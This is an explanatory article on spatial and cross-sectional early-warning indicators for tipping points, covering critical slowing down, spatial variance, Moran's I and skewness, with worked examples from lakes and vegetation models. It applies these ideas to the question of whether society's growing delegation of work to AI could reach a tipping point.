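# Spatial and cross-sectional early-warning indicators in place of long time series

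## Why do early warnings of a tipping point usually need a long record?

An early-warning indicator is a statistic that should change in a known direction before a system reaches a tipping point. A tipping point is a level of outside pressure at which the system shifts to another state, and often cannot easily return. Most indicators need a long series of measurements from a single system, such as one lake or one ice sheet. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, gathered 229 papers that tried an indicator on real data. Time series made up 77.7% of the data. Only 8% of the studies used spatial data, meaning readings from many places at once, and all of those came from ecology.

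Long records are rare, so ecologists began to ask whether measuring many places once or a few times could replace measuring one place for decades. The same question arises for human societies. Some researchers fear that a society could reach a tipping point as it hands more of its work and decisions to AI, and nobody has a long record of such a change.

### A lake that clears more slowly

A shallow lake is the standard example of a system with a tipping point. Its water can be clear, with plants covering the bed, or turbid, with floating algae dominant. The plants hold down the sediment and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear enough for them to get light. If fertiliser runoff from nearby farms rises a little every year, the lake may look much the same for a long time. Past some nutrient load, though, algae shade out the plants, the sediment comes loose and the lake becomes turbid.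 Cutting the runoff back to last year's level will not clear the water, because the turbid state also sustains itself. The load usually has to fall well below the level at which the lake became turbid, an effect ecologists call hysteresis.

Suppose a storm stirs up the lake while it is still clear. Far from the tipping point, the water settles quickly. Closer to it, the feedbacks that restore clear water are weaker, so the same storm leaves the lake murky for longer. Dakos and colleagues compare this to a ball in a well, which takes longer to roll back after a push as the sides of the well grow shallower. The speed of return is called the recovery rate, λ, and a λ of zero means no return. As some kinds of tipping point approach, λ falls towards zero. This is called critical slowing down, and most early-warning indicators are attempts to measure it.

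Measuring it directly would mean disturbing the lake on purpose, again and again, and timing each return. Usually nobody can do that, so researchers infer λ from the way the system responds to the small knocks that weather and chance deliver anyway. The simplest model of such a system is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where x is the distance from the usual state, dW stands for the random knocks and σ for their size. Without knocks, x would shrink to about 37% of its starting value in a time 1/λ, the return time. With knocks, two things follow.

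The knocks add σ² to the variance of x per unit of time, and the pull back towards the usual state removes 2λ times the current variance. The variance therefore settles at σ²/(2λ), where the two rates are equal.

Successive observations taken Δt apart have correlation φ = exp(−λΔt). A fraction φ of each deviation remains at the next observation, and the rest of that observation's deviation is new noise.

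As λ falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and φ rises towards 1. But the variance also depends on σ, so a run of stormy years would raise it even in a lake whose recovery was healthy. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) warn in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that a variable climate can produce this false alarm. In this model φ does not depend on σ, which makes it the safer indicator, but estimating it takes a lot of data.

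### What the record costs

If φ rises from 0.5 early in the record to 0.7 later, then in the model λ falls by roughly half, from 0.69 to 0.36 per sampling interval, and the return time grows from 1.4 intervals to 2.8. That is a serious loss of resilience. How many observations would it take to detect it?

An estimate of φ from n observations has a standard error of about √((1−φ²)/n). For φ values of 0.5 and 0.7, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √((0.75 + 0.51)/n), or √(1.26/n). For the gap of 0.2 to equal two standard errors, √(1.26/n) must be 0.1, so n must be 126. Two windows of this length require 252 observations, which is about 250 years of annual data or 21 years of monthly data.

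Even this calculation is optimistic. Estimates of φ fall both above and below the true value, so a system whose φ really rose from 0.5 to 0.7 would exceed the detection threshold only about half the time. Detecting the rise 80% of the time takes nearly 250 observations in each window.

Sampling more often helps little when a system recovers slowly. The 21 years apply to a system that recovers within a few months. If φ is instead 0.5 from one year to the next, monthly readings have a φ of about 0.94, which rises to 0.97 after the same loss of resilience. Distinguishing those two values takes about 926 months, or 77 years, of data per window, and continuous monitoring would only reduce that to about 74 years. The number of return times the record spans matters more than the number of readings, and a slow system goes through few return times in a human career.

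Large changes take far fewer observations to detect. By the same formula, which is rough at such small numbers, a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.95 would show with 17 observations in each window. But such a large rise comes late. In the textbook tipping point, called a fold, the resting state meets an unstable one and both vanish. As the system approaches it, λ shrinks with the square root of the distance still to go. By the time φ has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, the system has therefore covered nearly three-quarters of the distance that remained in the first window. By 0.95 it has covered more than 99%, so a warning from a short record would hardly be early.

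*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes a successful warning from an experiment in which Carpenter, Cole and colleagues set out to tip a whole lake. The lake held many small plankton-eating fish and 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 42 more bass in three batches over 2008 and 2009 so that predators would slowly take over the food web. They measured chlorophyll, a stand-in for algae, daily through three summers and computed the indicators over the preceding 28 days. They did the same in a nearby lake that they left alone. In the manipulated lake, the estimated recovery rate was close to zero for part of the summer of 2009 and again until late July 2010. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change in the food web was complete. Windows of 28 readings were enough because φ rose nearly to 1 and because plankton respond so fast that three summers held many return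 times. The researchers call the conditions ideal because they changed the lake slowly, sampled often and had an untouched lake for comparison.

Few records come close to that. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a rule of thumb of at least 30 to 50 observations per window, but with 50, the gap between φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.7 is only about 1.3 standard errors. The longest satellite records in the review by Dakos and colleagues cover about 50 years and often combine data from several sensors. Switching to a newer, less noisy sensor raises φ even if the system itself hasn't changed.

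Some abrupt shifts happen without slowing down first, and no amount of data can remove this limit. A megafire can push a forest directly into another state, random disturbances can tip a system while λ is still well above zero, or the pressure can rise faster than the system can follow. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing down before any of these, although Dakos and colleagues allow that the last may leave some trace. In certain models recovery even speeds up before the shift, because the pressure narrows the well instead of flattening it. Slowing down also precedes some smooth and reversible changes, so a rising φ is evidence that recovery is weakening but does not show whether an abrupt shift will follow. Dakos and colleagues found that 67.8% of studies reported a positive result and 3.4% a negative one, but these figures do not settle how reliable the warnings are, because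 most of the studies looked back at shifts already known to have happened.

### Handing work to AI

Adoption of AI is any reported use of AI by a unit, meaning one member of the set under study, such as a person, firm or country. Delegation to AI means handing tasks or decisions to AI systems without people redoing or fully checking them. An accountant who asks a chatbot to reword an email has adopted AI, while a bank that lets a model decide small loan applications without an officer reading them has delegated to it. Surveys of AI use mostly count adoption, but the fear of tipping is about delegation.

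Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the main statement of that fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people. Once AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep strict human oversight lose out to firms that cede control, states face the same pressure from rival states, and each system that slips from human control makes the others harder to control. In their account, this ends in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence without any AI staging a coup. They call for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops and list the location of the tipping points as an open research question, but they don't show that any tipping points exist. Most of their argument would still hold if human influence declined steadily, with no threshold.

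Others more readily assume a threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes dependence on AI as self-reinforcing once society passes critical thresholds, eventually making reversal practically impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats gradual delegation as one path to a permanent loss of human agency, but notes that dependence need not end there. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. By October 2026 the worry had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

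Two mathematical models from 2026 produce tipping. In one, from *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a learner hands a share of tasks to AI and loses skill through lack of practice. If the share is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the share grows whenever the AI's work looks better than the learner's own, the starting point determines whether the learner ends up skilled or dependent on AI. Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as qualitative and have not calibrated it to human behaviour.

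Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, recommend watching measures of human skill for critical slowing down, but their own model weakens the case for doing so. The model has a skilled state and a dependent one, and in simulations the population collapses towards dependence when AI capability K reaches about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. In the equations, a small lapse into delegation dies away at a rate proportional to 1 − K, which reaches zero only at K = 1. The simulated collapse comes sooner because random shocks push people over the boundary between the two states, and at K = 0.85 the rate is still 30% of its value at K = 0.5. Slowing down would be visible, but much of the tipping is driven by noise, and that kind of tipping gives the weakest warning.

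Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of skill decay but not yet the threshold. Their largest test, on school mathematics scores in 15 countries, also uses internet adoption in place of delegation, a substitution that the two definitions above rule out.

Whatever one makes of the models, the record is short. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, appeared in November 2022. A perfect monthly series starting then would hold about 46 readings by October 2026, against the 252 worked out above, and waiting another 200 months or so for the rest is impractical. Split into two windows of 23, the series could distinguish a φ of 0.5 only from one of about 0.9 or higher, so the system would have to lose some 85% of its recovery rate before the loss showed. The pressure has also changed over this period. Park and colleagues put K, averaged over four professional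 benchmarks, at 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that they date 25 months apart. Benchmarks flatter AI, as they acknowledge, but even half that rate of change would strain a method that needs the pressure to change slowly while noise disturbs the system.

### Three ways to use many units

When one system provides too few observations over time, observing many units at once may provide enough. There are three designs for doing this, and they rest on different assumptions.

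A spatial snapshot measures many coupled parts of one system at the same time, such as the water at hundreds of points on a lake on a single day. Currents connect the points, so a disturbance at one spreads to its neighbours, and when recovery is slow it spreads further before it fades. Statistics such as spatial variance and spatial correlation should reflect this, giving a warning about the lake as a whole. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points on complex networks* (Masuda, 2026) and *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) extend the idea from landscapes to networks, the form it would need for an economy in which firms trade with and copy one another.

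**Similar but separate units can serve as replicates.** In this case, 126 lakes share no water and each has its own weather. If all have the same λ and the same usual state, measuring each lake twice, a month apart, estimates φ as well as 126 months of measurements on one lake would. Nothing needs to spread from lake to lake, and the method works better if nothing does. The warning applies to the typical lake. The method works less well when the lakes share a shock, because one drought that hits all 126 at once gives much less information than 126 separate disturbances. The same problem arises with firms that face the same new AI model in the same week.

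Space-for-time substitution uses units at different stages to predict one unit's future. For example, lakes that carry a heavy nutrient load today serve as a forecast for lightly loaded ones. This requires no estimate of λ. If some lakes in the set have already tipped, the comparison can also suggest the load at which lakes tip, which a rising φ cannot do. The method assumes that the lakes differ because they are at different stages of the same process, and not because some are deeper or lie on different soil. The equivalent for AI is to predict the future of a cautious firm or country from one that already delegates heavily.

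## How can one snapshot of many places replace a long record?

The simplest case is a set of N lakes that share no water but have the same usual state, the same recovery rate λ and the same strength of random disturbances σ. Over the years, each lake fluctuates around its usual state with variance σ²/(2λ). Because each lake has its own weather, the lakes fluctuate independently, and the variance across them on any single day also estimates σ²/(2λ). When averages across many units equal averages of one unit over a long time, the system is called ergodic. That holds here because all the lakes have the same dynamics.

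Spatial variance is the ordinary sample variance of the units' states within one snapshot:

V = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1)

where xᵢ is the state of unit i and x̄ is the average of all units on that date.

Sampling many lakes takes far less time than monitoring one. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, as in the earlier example, the variance σ²/(2λ) grows 1.94 times. A variance estimated from N separate units has a relative standard error of about √(2/(N−1)), so 38 lakes, each sampled once early and once late, are enough to meet the same two-standard-error rule as before. With 72 lakes, the comparison detects the change 80% of the time. A single lake needed 252 monthly readings to meet the rule and nearly 500 to detect the change 80% of the time. But spatial variance, like variance over time, also rises in stormy weather.

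A formula from Masuda shows what V leaves out. For identical units, the expected spatial variance simplifies to

N/(N − 1) × (v − m)

where v is the variance over time of a single unit and m is the variance over time of the average of all units. If the units are independent, m is v/N and the formula reduces to v, as above. If all units move in lockstep, m equals v and the spatial variance is zero, however wildly they move. A drought that lowers every lake by the same amount therefore leaves no trace in V. That is useful when the drought is only a nuisance. It is a serious problem when the slow movement that should give the warning is common to all the units. Units whose usual states differ add a further term to V, which has nothing to do with recovery and which the next section takes up.

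### When neighbours exchange material

In most landscapes, water, seeds and animals move between patches, and this exchange changes what a snapshot looks like near a tipping point.

In a model of two cells, material flows from the fuller to the emptier at a rate D times the difference between them. This exchange does not change their average, which still recovers at the rate λ, but the difference between them shrinks faster, at the rate λ + 2D. As λ falls towards zero, differences still die out quickly because D has not changed, while deviations that the two cells share last longer and longer. The correlation between the cells is D/(λ + D). With D = 1, it rises from 0.5 when λ is 1 to 0.96 when λ is 0.04.

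*Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) treats the state of a long line of cells as a sum of waves. A wave with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wave's length in cells, recovers at the rate λ + Dk². Each wave follows the formula from the first section, so its variance is proportional to σ²/(2(λ + Dk²)). Adding up the waves on an endless line gives a variance of σ²/(4√(λD)) at any one point and a correlation of exp(−r/√(D/λ)) between two points a distance r apart. The correlation drops to about 37% over the distance √(D/λ), which is called the correlation distance.

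With D = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Recovery rate λ | Correlation distance (cells) | Correlation between neighbours | Variance with exchange | Variance without exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.25σ² | 0.5σ² |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.5σ² | 2σ² |
| 0.04 | 5 | 0.82 | 1.25σ² | 12.5σ² |

As λ falls from 1 to 0.04, the variance grows 5 times with exchange and 25 times without it. The formulas treat the line as continuous, and the exact figure for separate cells with exchange is 5.6. Exchange weakens the variance signal because each cell passes part of its deviation to its neighbours before it can build up. But exchange also makes neighbours more alike as λ falls, which gives a second signal that sealed units lack.

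The same calculation explains a related indicator, spectral reddening, in which long waves make up a growing share of the variation in a snapshot. As λ falls from 1 to 0.04, the variance of a wave about 6 cells long grows by a factor of 1.9, and that of a wave 63 cells long by a factor of 20. Exchange smooths out short waves whatever λ is, so only the long ones depend heavily on recovery.

The usual measure of likeness between neighbours is Moran's I:

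I = (N/W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if cells i and j are neighbours and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the wᵢⱼ. An I near 1 means neighbours are alike, and a random arrangement gives an I slightly below zero. A line of six cells with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 has an I of 0.6, while the same values in the order 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 have an I of −1. The spatial variance V is 1.2 in both cases because it does not depend on where the cells are.

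Replacing a long record with one snapshot assumes an area much larger than the correlation distance. In a small area the cells end up moving almost together, and both V and Moran's I subtract the snapshot's average. That average is the shared mode, which recovers most slowly, so subtracting it removes the part of the system that slows down most. On a ring of ten cells with D = 1, V grows by a factor of only 2.4 even if λ falls from 1 to 0. Moran's I rises from about 0.20 to about 0.45, whereas the correlation between neighbours on an endless line would approach 1.

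### Lopsided snapshots

In the linear model, a push up and a push down fade equally fast, so the states of the units spread evenly on both sides of the average. Near a tipping point they may not. Spatial skewness measures the lopsidedness:

g = [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³/N] / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/N]^(3/2)

Skewness is zero for a symmetrical spread, positive if there is a long tail of high values and negative if there is a long tail of low ones.

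Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, give two reasons for a tail to appear. The first is that deviations towards the alternative state take longer to fade than deviations away from it. Near a fold, a better approximation to the pull on a cell is dx/dt = −λx − x², where x is again the distance from the usual state. A cell pushed past the rim of the well, at x = −λ, carries on to the other state. Halfway to the rim, the pull back is λ²/4, compared with 3λ²/4 at the same distance on the opposite side. Cells that move towards the rim therefore stay there longer, and a snapshot catches more of them. The second reason is flickering, in which single cells jump to the alternative state and back before the system as a whole has shifted.

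The direction of the skew depends on which state the system might shift to. Grassland at risk of turning into desert develops a tail of nearly bare cells, so its skewness turns negative, while a clear lake at risk of turning turbid develops a tail of spots thick with algae, which turns its skewness positive. An analyst therefore needs to know what the alternative state looks like to say in advance which change would be a warning.

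The skewness can also reverse direction. It moves away from zero as the first few cells flip and form a tail, then returns to near zero once about half have flipped, because the distribution then has two humps of similar size. On maps that record only presence or absence, it instead rises steadily as vegetation disappears. If a share p of the cells has vegetation, the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is −2.7 at 90% cover, zero at 50% and +2.7 at 10%. Because this depends only on p, it adds no information beyond the cover itself.

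### The founding model studies

Researchers first tested these ideas in simulated ecosystems, where they know when the tipping point will come. In a conference talk, *Spatial indicators of catastrophic regime shifts in ecological systems*, Guttal and Jayaprakash (2008) reported that variance and skewness computed from snapshots indicated how close a simulated system was to its transition, and that much shorter time series were then enough. This held whether material moved only locally or often made long jumps. In the full study a year later, they simulated vegetation on a line and on a plane and pushed it towards collapse. They proposed that rising spatial variance together with a peak in spatial skewness is an unambiguous sign of approaching collapse. Once this sign appeared, grazing had to be reduced quickly to save the vegetation.

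Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, asked whether the spatial signal comes earlier than the temporal one. They used a grid of up to 800 by 800 cells. In each cell, biomass X changes at the rate

X(1 − X/K) − cX²/(1 + X²)

plus whatever flows in from the four neighbouring cells. The first term is growth up to a limit K, the carrying capacity, which varied at random from cell to cell around 7.5. The second is loss to grazing, and c, the same everywhere, is its maximum rate. They raised c from 1 to 3 in a thousand steps. The spatial variance peaked at c ≈ 2.08. The variance over time of the average biomass, computed over a trailing window of 50 to 150 steps, peaked at c ≈ 2.30, almost 110 steps later. Their explanation is that a window always contains old data from when the system was safer, whereas a snapshot holds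 only the present.

This is an advantage, but the peak is a late warning. Average biomass had already fallen by nearly half when the variance peaked. Fernández and Fort's formula for the fold implies that a uniform landscape with K = 7.5 would tip at c ≈ 2.02, slightly before the peak. The basic model also has no random disturbances. Its cells differ because K differs, and the variance rises sharply because the poorer cells collapse before the richer ones. The peak therefore marks a shift already under way, rather than the slowing of recovery before one.

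Fernández and Fort simulated a manager who stops raising c as soon as the variance peaks. Whether that was soon enough to prevent collapse depended on the strength of exchange. With a weak exchange of 0.1, biomass settled at an intermediate level, with some cells high and some low. With an exchange of 0.5, biomass kept falling until the whole grid collapsed, although stopping at c = 1.9 would have prevented this.

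Their figures also show a trade-off between the two signals. As exchange increased from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 1.0, the peak spatial variance fell from 4.3 to 2.3 and then 1.6, while the covariance between neighbours, divided by that variance, rose from 27% to 77% and then 90%. A sample of only nine points from the grid still showed a noticeable peak in variance, which is encouraging for anyone without satellite images.

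A chapter of Dakos's doctoral thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011), made the case for spatial correlation using models of an overgrazed resource, a lake overloaded with nutrients, and the interaction between plants and murky water in a shallow lake. Each model ran on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, which exchanged material with their four neighbours and received independent random disturbances. Dakos raised the pressure in small steps, ran the model for 1,000 time steps after each, and computed Moran's I from the final state. For comparison, he followed 25 randomly chosen cells over the last 100 time steps and computed φ, the correlation of each cell's value with its previous one. Both methods used 2,500 readings. He stopped the analysis when the first cell flipped, so the result does not depend on collapse already under way, as the peak in the grazing model does.

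Dakos scored each indicator by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 if the indicator rises at every step towards the tipping point. In one set of runs of the plant and murky-water model, Moran's I scored 0.83 and φ scored 0.26 when exchange was strong. When exchange was weak, Moran's I scored 0.10, which is indistinguishable from chance, and φ scored 0.31. Across the three models, correlation between neighbours rose most clearly when exchange was strong and the cells differed in their conditions. Two of these findings follow from the formulas above, since there is no correlation to measure when D is near zero and φ does not need neighbours.

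More recently, *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems* (2025) retested the indicators on a harvesting model with 100 by 100 cells. Spatial variance and spatial correlation performed well. Spatial skewness performed poorly, which is a reason not to include a peak in skewness in the test.

### Pressure that rises quickly

Another possible advantage of a snapshot is that it does not need a window during which the pressure stays nearly constant. Clarke and colleagues tested how much this helps by simulating a ring of ten coupled points with a fold. In 5,000 runs they raised the pressure and stopped 90% of the way to the tipping point, and in another 5,000 they kept the pressure constant. Their score is roughly the chance that an indicator rises more strongly in a run heading for the tipping point than in one that is not, so 0.5 is no better than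 guessing.

How well the indicators work depends on the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which the pressure changes. Temporal indicators worked only when this ratio was below about 0.1, even with the best window length. Spatial indicators on uncoupled points did better than temporal ones at every ratio and kept some skill up to a ratio of about 1. Spatial indicators also raised fewer false alarms when the system was moving away from its tipping point. But they lost all skill once the correlation distance reached roughly the size of the whole ring, while the temporal indicators, computed on the ring's average, were unaffected.

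Strong exchange between places harms some spatial indicators but creates the correlation between neighbours that others measure, which is why the findings of Clarke and colleagues and of Dakos seem to conflict. Clarke and colleagues tested spatial variance and the similarity of the whole pattern from one moment to the next, on ten points, and exchange harms both indicators. They did not test whether correlation between neighbours grows, though they note that growth in the correlation distance could itself be a signal. Dakos tested this on a much larger grid, where correlation had room to spread, and found that strong exchange helps. Both kinds of indicator fail when the system is too small or too tightly coupled to have independent parts.

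Spatial indicators also stop working when the pressure changes too fast. Clarke and colleagues estimate the ratio at 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest if the pressure changes over 50 years, which is at or beyond the edge of where spatial indicators worked in their model. Neither spatial nor time-series indicators give usable warning for a system that is both tightly coupled and under fast-rising pressure. AI capability has moved a long way in a few years, so the main attraction of spatial indicators for AI is that they tolerate faster change, and the main thing to find out is how tightly firms or countries are coupled.

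### Could chance have produced the pattern?

An indicator computed from a snapshot needs a baseline for comparison. The standard test for correlation is to shuffle the cells at random many times and count how often a shuffled map has a correlation at least as high as the real one. For example, six cells with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 can be arranged in 20 different orders, and only two of them reach a Moran's I of 0.6. Chance alone would produce a value that high one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of a real pattern. With thousands of cells, the test can detect much weaker correlation. The same method works equally well for the spectrum and for patch-size distributions, which count the clumps of vegetation of each size.

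Reshuffling a map's values cannot test variance or skewness, because it leaves both unchanged. Kéfi and colleagues instead recommend coarse-graining, a method they credit to unpublished work by Eby, Guttal and others. The analyst divides the map into blocks, replaces each block with its average and computes the variance of those averages. When similar cells cluster together, whole blocks are high or low, so their averages differ more than on a random map, where high and low cells cancel within each block. For example, in blocks of two, the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 become 1, 2, 3, with a variance of 1, while the order 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 becomes 2, 2, 2, with a variance of zero. The average variance over all 20 possible orders is 0.6. For a real map, the analyst compares the variance of the block averages with the variances from reshuffled copies coarse-grained the same way.

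Coarse-graining, or averaging over blocks of cells, matters most for maps of presence and absence. The manual for *spatialwarnings*, a free package of these tests for the statistics language R, warns that variance and skewness can be spurious for discrete data. As with skewness above, if a share p of cells is covered, the variance is p(1 − p) wherever the plants stand. Averaging over blocks makes both measures depend on the plants' arrangement.

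The method doesn't work for separate units such as firms or countries, because coarse-graining detects variance that comes from clustering, and separate units don't cluster. If 126 unconnected lakes slow down, V rises, but the coarse-grained variance looks just like that of the reshuffled copies. The only comparison left is with the same units at another date.

Even for coupled cells, one snapshot is not enough for a warning. A correlation distance of 5 cells could mean a λ of 0.04 with D = 1 or a healthy λ of 1 with D = 25, and the map cannot distinguish them. The warning has to come from the trend over several snapshots, and variance and correlation are more informative together than apart. By the formulas for the long line, a fall in λ raises both the variance and the correlation distance. Stronger knocks raise only the variance, while more exchange lengthens the correlation distance and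 lowers the variance. A simultaneous rise in σ² and D can still mimic a fall in λ. If both grow 25 times, variance and correlation distance each grow 5 times, as in the table. Two snapshots taken close together would distinguish the two cases, because they show how fast deviations fade.

Kéfi and colleagues suggest using Kendall's τ to measure the trend in an indicator, either over snapshots from successive dates or over places along a gradient of stress. Using places along a gradient is a space-for-time substitution and needs its own justification. Using successive dates takes time, though much less than a long record. If the indicator had no trend and the snapshots were independent, three snapshots would appear in rising order one time in six, and four would do so one time in 24. Four snapshots in rising order are therefore the fewest that can pass the customary 5% test, and a trend with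 any reversals needs more.

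## What goes wrong when the units are not alike?

The 38 lakes that could replace 252 monthly readings all had the same usual state. Real lakes differ in depth, soil and fish, so some stay murkier than others for decades, and a snapshot of them shows variance even on a day when nothing has disturbed any of them. In August 2026 Masuda separated this variance from the kind that carries a warning. The expected spatial variance is a sum:

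E[V] = S + Φ

S is the variance of the units' usual states, so it measures the lasting differences between them. Φ comes from fluctuations, meaning each unit's deviation from its usual state on the day of the snapshot. It equals N/(N − 1) × (v − m), as before, except that v is now the average of the units' variances over time. The split is exact at any distance from a tipping point and requires only that each unit's fluctuations average to zero.

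Only Φ can grow without limit as recovery slows, and a large S makes that growth hard to detect in V. Suppose the lakes' usual states vary nine times as much as the fluctuations do, so that S is 9 and Φ is 1. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, Φ grows to 1.94, but V grows only from 10 to 10.94. By the same two-standard-error rule, detecting that 9% rise takes about 500 lakes instead of 38.

S also changes as the pressure rises. Near a fold, the usual states shift faster and faster, and S can rise or fall as a result, depending on the system. S stays finite, but a steep fall in it can hide the growth of Φ until just before the tipping point.

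MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, explain how the spatial variance V can fall as a network approaches collapse. In one of their models, each unit has a low state and a high state, and each neighbour gives it support equal to the coupling strength D times the neighbour's state. With all neighbours at 5 and D at 0.2, a unit with ten neighbours receives 10 and a unit with two receives 2. If D falls to 0.1, they receive 5 and 1. The units' usual states move closer together, so V falls while the whole network moves towards collapse. Bandara and colleagues simulated falling coupling in four models. In each model, the raw spatial variance steepened detectably before the tipping point in at most 20% of the networks.

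### A slow movement that all units share

Unlikeness can also help, as a pair of coupled units shows. Each unit recovers at rate a and is pulled by the other at rate b = 0.5:

dx₁ = (−a x₁ + b x₂) dt + σ dW₁
dx₂ = (−a x₂ + b x₁) dt + σ dW₂

This is the pair of exchanging cells from before, with a = λ + D and b = D. The average of the two units recovers at rate a − b and their difference at rate a + b, so the pair tips when a falls to 0.5. The table shows what happens when a falls from 1 to 0.6.

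| | a = 1 | a = 0.6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate of the average | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Variance of the average | 0.5σ² | 2.5σ² | 5 times |
| Variance of the difference | 0.67σ² | 0.91σ² | 1.36 times |
| Expected spatial variance | 0.33σ² | 0.45σ² | 1.36 times |
| Correlation between the units | 0.5 | 0.83 | |

In this pair, the common movement that recovers most slowly, called the shared mode, is a rise or fall of both units by the same amount. Spatial variance depends only on the difference between the units, so the shared mode does not affect it. Even at the tipping point, spatial variance would reach only 0.5σ².

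The correlation b/a does reflect the change, but estimating it takes many such pairs or the same pair on many dates. One snapshot of a single pair always gives a Moran's I of −1, because one unit must lie as far above the pair's average as the other lies below it.

Masuda proves more generally that if every unit follows the same equation, has the same number of connections and receives equally strong shocks, the shared mode moves all units equally and the expected spatial variance approaches a finite value. Spatial indicators also lost their skill on Clarke and colleagues' uniform ring once the points moved together.

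Suppose only the first unit weakens, while the second keeps a rate of 1. The pair tips when the first unit's rate reaches 0.25. At 0.26, the expected spatial variance is 6.5σ², about 20 times its starting value. The first unit now moves about twice as far as the second in the shared mode, so part of the slow movement appears in the difference between them.

How much of it appears depends on how uneven the shared mode is. If vᵢ is the distance that unit i moves in it, the uniformity is

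ρ = (Σvᵢ)² / (N Σvᵢ²)

which is 1 when all units move equally. For two units that move by 2 and 1, ρ is 0.9. Subtracting the snapshot's average removes a share ρ of the squared movement and leaves 1 − ρ, here a tenth. The growing part of the spatial variance is then

(σₑ² / 2λ) × (1 − ρ)/(N − 1)

where λ is the recovery rate of the shared mode and σₑ is the strength with which random knocks excite it. If the knocks fall only on units that have no influence on the shared mode, σₑ is zero and the warning never comes. Otherwise any unevenness makes the variance grow without limit in this formula, although a small 1 − ρ delays the growth.

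### Indicators that can move either way

Skewness, Moran's I and kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outlying units are, all divide by a power of the variance, and this removes the warning. Close to the tipping point, a snapshot consists mostly of the shared mode multiplied by γ, a random number that gives the size and direction of the movement that day. As λ falls, γ tends to grow, but it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves the shape of the shared mode, which depends on the connections between units and on each unit's own strength.

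If three units move by 1, 1 and 4 in the shared mode, the skewness is about +0.71 when γ is positive and about −0.71 when it is negative. Very close to the tipping point, the two signs are equally likely, so the expected skewness is zero. This argument uses linear equations, so it does not cover the lopsided tail that Kéfi and colleagues expect near a tipping point.

As a system nears a tipping point, Moran's I approaches a fixed value that differs from one system to another. In a line of four units, it approaches 0.33 if they move by 1, 1, 3 and 3, and −1 if they move by 1, 3, 1 and 3. The alternating pattern arises when the second and fourth units recover weakly on their own and the other two recover strongly. Moran's I averages −0.33 for four independent units, so approaching a tipping point raises it in the first case and lowers it in the second. An analyst who does not already know the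 shared mode cannot tell whether a rise or a fall is the warning.

A related indicator, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation across units divided by their average. It usually levels off too, because the average also contains γ, but Masuda notes that it may grow for a while first. This helps to explain why it performed best in earlier simulations by MacLaren and colleagues, who ran four models on 35 networks and counted how often each indicator gave a usable signal. The coefficient of variation succeeded in 76.3% of cases, skewness in 69.4%, spatial variance in 54.3%, Moran's I in 48.0% and kurtosis in 42.3%.

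These rates are more favourable to the raw indicators than the 2026 results, partly because the studies scored indicators differently. MacLaren and colleagues also accepted an indicator that first fell and then rose at least as steeply near the tipping point, whereas Bandara and colleagues required that it not fall beforehand. The stricter rule is better suited to monitoring, because an indicator that turns upwards only at the end gives little time to act.

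Much of the success in the 2025 simulations also came from S. In runs towards the high state, the units with the most neighbours came close to tipping first and pulled away from the rest, which raised both the coefficient of variation and the skewness. On a square grid, where every cell has the same number of neighbours, skewness succeeded in only two of ten conditions. Such a rise can still be a useful warning, but it measures how unequally the units respond to pressure, not how slowly they recover.

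### Why more units may not help

For independent units, the relative standard error of spatial variance is √(2/(N − 1)), which shrinks as N grows. Close to a tipping point, it tends to √2 however many units there are, the same as for two independent units. This happens because every unit is responding to the same γ, so V is roughly γ² times a constant. Since γ is normally distributed, γ² has a standard deviation √2 times its mean.

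With an error of √2, a single snapshot can easily miss a large rise in variance. About half of snapshots would show less than half the expected variance, and a quarter would show less than a tenth of it. If the steady state is replaced by regular cycles (a Hopf bifurcation), the shared movement has two random sizes instead of one, and the error ends up between 1 and √2.

How soon this limit takes hold depends on the network. In an example with 100 connected units and a ρ of 0.9, all patterns of movement start with a recovery rate of 1, and then only the shared mode slows down. The formulas for V give the following.

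| Recovery rate of the shared mode | Expected V, relative to the start | Relative error of one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
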